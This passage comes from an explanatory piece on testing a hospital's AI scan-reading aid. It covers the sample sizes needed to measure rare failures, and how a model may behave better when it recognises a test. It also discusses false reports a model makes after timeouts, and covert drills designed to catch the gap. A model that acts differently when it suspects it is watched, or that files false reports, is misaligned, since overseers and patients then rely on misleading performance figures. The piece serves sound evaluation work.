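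A hundred cases are enough to distinguish A from B but not B from C. If the results are independent, B's lead of 15 points over C has a standard error of about 13. Measuring rare failures takes even larger samples. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of timeouts lead to a false report, the hospital must observe about 300 timeouts with no false reports. Each scan should also be tested several times, because results can vary between attempts. In Realtime-Bench, the best success rate in real time was 44%, but no model succeeded in all three attempts on more than 36% of tasks.

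### When the model recognises the test

A language model may behave better in a test than at work if it recognises the test, and deadline tests are easy to recognise. Real users seldom say that a mistake loses three points, and Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify a confidence threshold at all. A scan that always stops at exactly second 30, or a colleague who never replies, could also reveal that the scenario is a test.

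Stated targets still help measure whether a model can adjust its caution. To learn what the model does without being told, the tester needs separate runs in which the instructions match everyday use and the model isn't told how it will be scored. The scans should come from the hospital's own archive, and the interruptions should follow the irregular pattern of real ones.

If testers can read the model's reasoning, they should count the runs in which it mentions a test separately. Suppose the model makes false reports after 1% of timeouts in those runs and 6% in the others. The overall rate then depends mostly on how often the model mentions a test, and 6% is the better forecast for the ward. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down, so the other runs may include some in which it was suspicious.

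The hospital can also run drills on live scans that a radiologist has already read. The aid receives them through the usual software at the usual hours, with a shorter deadline on a few chosen at random. Its results go to the tester instead of the worklist, so they don't affect anyone's care, and the aid has little evidence that a drill isn't ordinary work. If it sends accurate reports after 99% of timeouts in the laboratory but 90% in the drills, the hospital should assume 90% in its planning while it finds out whether harder scans or the change of setting caused the difference.
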